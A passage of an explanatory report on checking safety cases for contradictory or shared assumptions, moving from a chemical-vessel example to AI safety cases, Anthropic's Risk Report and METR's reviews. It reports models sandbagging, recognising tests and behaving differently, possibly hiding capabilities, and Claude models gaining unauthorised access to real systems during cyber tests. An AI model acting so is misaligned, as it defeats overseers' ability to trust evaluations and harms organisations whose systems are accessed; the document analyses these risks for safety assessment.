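If everything disappears, the structure is acyclic. V2 and V3 disappear at once because V1 mentions both of their quantities, and then V1 disappears too. For the pumps, neither step removes anything.

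A reviewer can check a loop of assumptions for contradictions by merging some of them. For example, the first two pump assumptions together imply that A and C are in the same state, which directly contradicts the third. In a large safety case, merging can produce very long lists of combinations, so a general-purpose solver may be more practical.

All of these methods require consistent names. If one team writes about "the relief valve" and another calls the same device "the vent", the software treats them as two quantities and passes nothing between them. The methods also need the shared facts to be stated. In the earlier example of ten pieces of equipment on one backup battery, no two assumptions share a quantity until someone adds that the total cannot exceed 100 per cent.

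### Recording a conflict as a defeater

Once a reviewer finds a contradiction, the company needs to track it until someone resolves it. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, the reviewer adds a "defeater", a stated reason to doubt some part of the argument. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that a defeater can start as a vague suspicion that something is missing. Anyone who investigates it adds an argument beneath it that confirms or refutes the doubt.

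Until someone refutes the defeater, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top claim. For the vessel, a reviewer could attach the defeater "V1, V2 and V3 cannot all be true during a runaway" to the step that joins the two hazard arguments. The top claim would then show as unsupported, even though both branches look complete.

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues derived cruder rules from the GSN standard. These rules also mark anything that depends on an untrue assumption as "not true", but that does not show that the vessel is dangerous.

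There are three ways to resolve the vessel's defeater:

- **Refute it.** The engineers might show that V1 and V2 describe different valves, so that there was no contradiction. The defeater can stay in the safety case as a note for later readers who have the same doubt.
- **Confirm it and make changes.** The company could limit V2 to ordinary batches and install a scrubber. It then marks the defeater as "addressed" and adds an explanation of the original problem.
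- **Confirm it and accept the risk.** Assurance 2.0 allows this only if the company can justify that the remaining risk is insignificant, which would be hard for a runaway reaction.

Bloomfield and colleagues reject special logics for drawing conclusions from contested premises. They regard defeaters as temporary and want the company to repair the argument before anyone judges whether the top claim is true. Their report covers how to record and assess doubts, but leaves how to search for them to a separate document.

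### Is formal logic worth the effort?

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveys twenty papers that propose writing some or all of a safety or security argument in a formal notation. Six of them claimed or implied that machine checking would justify greater confidence in the conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence for this. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may be unable to read formal logic. If they misunderstand how the system manages risk as a result, formalising the argument could make the system less safe.

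Graydon accepts that a machine can detect incompatible premises, which are a flaw in an argument's form. The question is whether such flaws are common and whether people miss them. Rushby cites the study of three safety cases as a sign that human review is unreliable and that software could help. But Graydon points out, in discussing another paper that relied on the study, that none of the kinds of fallacy in it is strictly a flaw of form. A proof checker would not have detected, for instance, that a piece of evidence was irrelevant.

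A program can also accept a bad argument because it does not check what the words mean. In Graydon's example, the premises are that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. A program concludes that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river. Ambiguity can also make a program miss a real contradiction or report one that does not exist, for example when one team uses "open" to mean "fully open" and another uses it to mean "not completely shut".

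Rushby's example is a small counterpoint, because translating a published argument into PVS showed that its paragraph on software quality was not properly connected to the rest. But Rushby agrees that the benefits are unproven and has called for experiments. Graydon suggests asking one group of volunteers to look only for flaws of meaning and another to look for flaws of form as well, then measuring how long each group takes and how many flaws of form the second group misses. Murugesan and colleagues' favourable feedback does not measure either.

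Formalising assumptions is easier to justify than formalising whole arguments. A company can write twenty assumptions about pressures, valves and temperatures as simple constraints and leave the rest of the safety case in ordinary language. This takes much less work than a complete proof and keeps the argument readable, and a solver can still check all the assumptions together for contradictions.

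### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read ordinary text, so they might find contradictions without translation. Yu and colleagues asked four of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review existing GSN safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also invented some and gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still needed.

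They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and these scores do not measure what share of the flaws a model would find. Their instructions also followed the GSN standard's review process, which does not include comparing assumptions in different branches. All four models are now well behind the best available, so a similar test today might give better results.

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) measured error rates on a simpler task. They planted defects, one at a time, in 112 short arguments with known structures and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review each argument three times.

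| Test | Result for the language model |
|---|---|
| Missing field, found in all three reviews | 93% |
| Claim that ends up supporting itself, found in all three reviews | 97% |
| Duplicate label, or link to something that does not exist, found in all three reviews | 100% |
| Objections to correct arguments | 9.8% (11 of 112) |
| Different verdicts on the same correct argument | 6.2% |

A simple program found every planted defect, raised no false alarms and took about a thousandth of a second per argument, compared with almost three seconds for the model. The model objected to 13.8 per cent of the correct arguments that contained an exception and 5.6 per cent of those that didn't, sometimes because it mistook a statement that blocks a conclusion for one that supports it.

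These rates may not carry over to contradictory assumptions, which depend on meaning, or to safety cases, which are far longer than arguments of three to ten statements. If similar rates did apply, a model checking 1,000 groups of assumptions, 5 of them contradictory, would probably find all 5 but would also flag about 98 sound groups. Engineers would then have to examine more than 100 reports to find the 5 real contradictions.

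*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes using language models to find defeaters as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. Yu and colleagues report that Graydon and Lehman, who reviewed the evidence in 2025, wanted more research before deciding whether language models can do this kind of work.

Bąba and Chudziak recommend using exact checks wherever they exist and keeping language models for questions that need judgement. For the vessel, a model could suggest that "the relief valve" and "the vent" are the same device and draft V1, V2 and V3 as constraints. An engineer would confirm that the constraints preserve the meaning of the original sentences, and a solver would test whether all three can be true together.

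## How do AI safety cases mix assumptions about a model?

AI developers now write safety cases too, and many of their assumptions concern what a model can do, what it is inclined to do, and whether tests reveal either. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues published an early framework for arguing that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Its main arguments are that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that the model would not cause it even if it could. A fourth argument, for much more powerful systems, relies on advice from AI systems that have proved credible. Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute has built its safety case templates on this framework.

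| Argument | Assumption about capability | Assumption about disposition | Assumption about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Some step the harm requires is beyond the model | None: even a hostile model would fail | The testers brought out the model's full ability |
| Safeguards would prevent it | The model may be able to cause the harm, but not to defeat the safeguards | The model or its user may try | The attempts in the tests were at least as good as real ones |
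| The model would not do it | The model may be able to cause the harm | The model will not try | The model behaves in use as it does in tests |

### "Incapable" and "capable but safe"

A developer can make a sound argument by cases: either the model cannot cause the harm, or it can, but the safeguards or the model's good behaviour prevent it. The developer does not need to know which case is true.

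Both branches must use the same capability threshold. If one covers a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack and the other covers a model that can carry one out alone, neither covers a model that cannot carry one out alone but can help a novice do so.

The evidence in the "capable" branch of a safety case must apply to a capable model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model can cause the harm, and its safeguards failed in 1 per cent of tests. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1 per cent for each attempt. But if the tested model was incapable, the 1 per cent is the failure rate for an incapable model. Against a capable model the safeguards might fail 20 per cent of the time, which would make the risk 2 per cent.

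A safety case can also use the same refusals to support two contradictory claims about a model. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions about weapons and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly, so it scores 8 per cent when refusals count as wrong answers. One sub-argument cites that score to show that the model knows little about weapons, while another cites the 90 refusals to show that it withholds dangerous knowledge. But the refusals protected people only if the model knew the answers, and in that case the score understates its knowledge.

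### Tests on a model without refusal training

Developers can separate the two explanations by testing a variant of the model that has no refusal training. "The model never refuses" is false of the released model, but it can serve as a bounding assumption:

1. The variant scores at most 30 per cent on the test.
2. However people use the released model, it can do no better than the variant.
3. A model that scores 30 per cent or less cannot cause the harm.
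4. Therefore the released model cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion depends on step 2, not on the released model answering every question. Step 2 plays the same role as monotonicity did for the coolant temperature, but it can't be justified by physics. It could fail if removing the refusals damaged other skills, if the variant comes from an earlier stage of training, or if the released model has better tools and more time to work. The testers may also have failed to draw out the variant's full ability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported this last problem when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. It had drawn out too little of the model's ability to be confident in the result.

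A model can also hold back without refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic checked for this in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic had a model look for refusals and sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, including tests of partly trained versions. Anthropic thought a sandbagging model would probably reveal this in its written reasoning at least some of the time, though not every time. Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true of more capable models.

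Even a good bound from the variant is only an upper bound on the model's ability. The variant is the least favourable case for the claim "the model cannot do it", but it is poor evidence for or against "the model would not do it", because refusal training changes whether the model would. If a developer also relies on the model to look for problems, high ability supports the safety case, as the scrubber's capacity did for the vessel. The developer then needs a lower bound on the model's ability, which the variant's best score does not provide.

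Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They also ran without the cyber safeguards that released models have, as is standard in such tests. The missing safeguards made the tested system more dangerous than the released one, while being told about a simulation could have made a model either more reckless or better behaved. The incidents therefore prove that these models could gain such access, but they give neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often a released model would do so.

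In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call useful simplifications of this kind "felicitous falsehoods", a term they borrow from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. They ask the safety case's author to show that each one is "true enough" for the decision. "The model never refuses" is not even approximately true of a released model, so it is acceptable only if it overstates the risk, and the author has to show that it does.

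### Anthropic's split into cases

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines all three kinds of argument. One section covers misalignment, which is roughly a tendency to act in ways that a well-informed, reasonable person would object to. It divides the risk into three cases:

- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about;
- unknown misalignment that is "pervasive", meaning that it affects the model across a wide range of situations;
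- unknown misalignment that is "context-dependent", meaning that it appears only in situations narrow enough for testing to miss.

For each case, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The overall risk is the sum of the risks from the three cases.

In its risk report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely (Claim 3) and that its harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated (Claim 6). These claims are compatible because Claim 6 is about what would happen if the misalignment existed. But the evidence for Claim 6 has to hold even if Anthropic's tests have missed something serious. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, rejects Claim 6 for this reason, arguing that if the misalignment exists, it has gone undetected, so the company is unlikely to have mitigated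 it.

The list of cases can be no better than the list of dangers it is based on. Anthropic identifies eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and Claim 7 is that this threat modelling is sufficient. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but disagrees that ruling out these eight pathways rules out all others. Anthropic's section also excludes harm from sloppy code and honest mistakes, so a safety case covering all harm from autonomous models would need another branch.

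Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to reason or act without revealing it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The arguments about the three cases are not independent, even though the cases exclude one another.

### When several arguments share an assumption

A shared assumption creates a different problem from a contradictory one. All three kinds of argument usually assume, in some form, that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. Because the arguments agree on this, a solver will not find a conflict.

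The effect on confidence is the reverse of the effect of a contradiction. Suppose a claim has three lines of support, any one of which is enough, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing for reasons of its own. If those reasons are independent, all three lines fail once in 1,000 times. Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the tests do not represent real use, and that all three lines fail if so. The chance of losing all support is

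0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 20.08%

A fourth line of the same kind would reduce this only to 20.008 per cent. The developer would gain far more from one argument that does not depend on test behaviour.

If the top claim needs all three sub-arguments, sharing the assumption raises the chance that they all hold to 58 per cent (0.8 × 0.9³). If each relied on a separate, independent assumption with the same 20 per cent doubt, the chance would be 37 per cent.

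The shared assumption is increasingly doubtful. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and that it thinks they may do this more consistently than researchers believe. A model might hold back in a test because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or in order to be deployed or monitored less. It could then look less capable in one test and better behaved in another, so the errors in both sub-arguments would make it seem safer than it is.

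Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessment of how well aligned they are. Mowshowitz replies that this awareness matters much more if a model is dangerously misaligned, since that model has the most to hide. Both can be right, because test results may be reliable for most models but unreliable for a dangerously misaligned one, which is what the safety case has to rule out.

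Anthropic's split between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment shows part of this problem. Mowshowitz points out that the narrow trigger for context-dependent misalignment could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, so a model that behaves well only in tests belongs to the context-dependent case. Anthropic is less confident about that case than about pervasive misalignment, and Mowshowitz finds the arguments for it weak.

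Assumptions in a safety case can also support each other circularly. Tests of a model's abilities are more trustworthy if the model cannot hide them, but much of the evidence that models cannot hide their abilities comes from tests. Mowshowitz notes that a strong covert capability could include recognising those tests. When each claim relies on the other, at least one needs independent support. That support could come from real use or from inside the model, provided that interpreting the evidence does not rely on the same tests.

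The shared assumption can fail even if no model recognises a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce and publish new evidence than check whether a company's safety case is coherent, because the claims in these cases are too imprecise to verify.

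### What METR's agreement rests on

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

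This is a legitimate use of alternative support. But an argument from limited capability gets weaker as models improve, and the other arguments could not simply replace it because METR has doubts about them.

Evidence that a model has limited capability is already harder to obtain. In an earlier report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its tests had become too easy to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that this did not adequately support the conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture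 increases in models' capabilities". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An author can reduce the problems caused by mixed assumptions by stating which models an argument covers. In a pilot risk report about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) listed the conditions a later model must meet for the analysis to apply to it. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Listing these conditions makes it clear that the conclusion depends on the assumption of limited capability.

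### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights provide only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases too often amount to a developer testing a finished model and finding no serious problem. They want the argument to start with a list of hazards and cover a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to its retirement.

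This would help with the shared assumption if the added evidence did not come from more tests of the same kind, but their own example shows that it often might. The example's top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch covers deceptive models, and another covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only the deception branch includes evidence about whether models know they are being tested, although the weapons branch relies on measured falls in harmful output and on how long testers take to break the safeguards. If models recognise tests, both branches have a problem, but only the deception branch has a place to record it.

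Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. Without that argument, the author does not have to state that the test results carry over to real use.

Barrett and colleagues worked through a safety decision in more detail. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The danger is that the agent might be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. The method requires the company to check that the safety argument is valid and rests on evidence, that its simplifications are true enough, and that any disagreement with outside sources has an explanation. The decision-maker must also show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. Barrett and colleagues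 designed tests for this but did not try them on anyone.

Applying the method led Barrett and colleagues to withdraw the safety case's inherited justification for the oversight of the agent's code and to examine three timing problems. First, there is a delay between detecting a problem and responding to it. Second, the agent may become more capable during the period the claim covers, so an assumption about what it cannot do could be true when the decision is made but false a month later. Third, switching off the agent would not remove its code from robots that the company has already shipped and customers are using.
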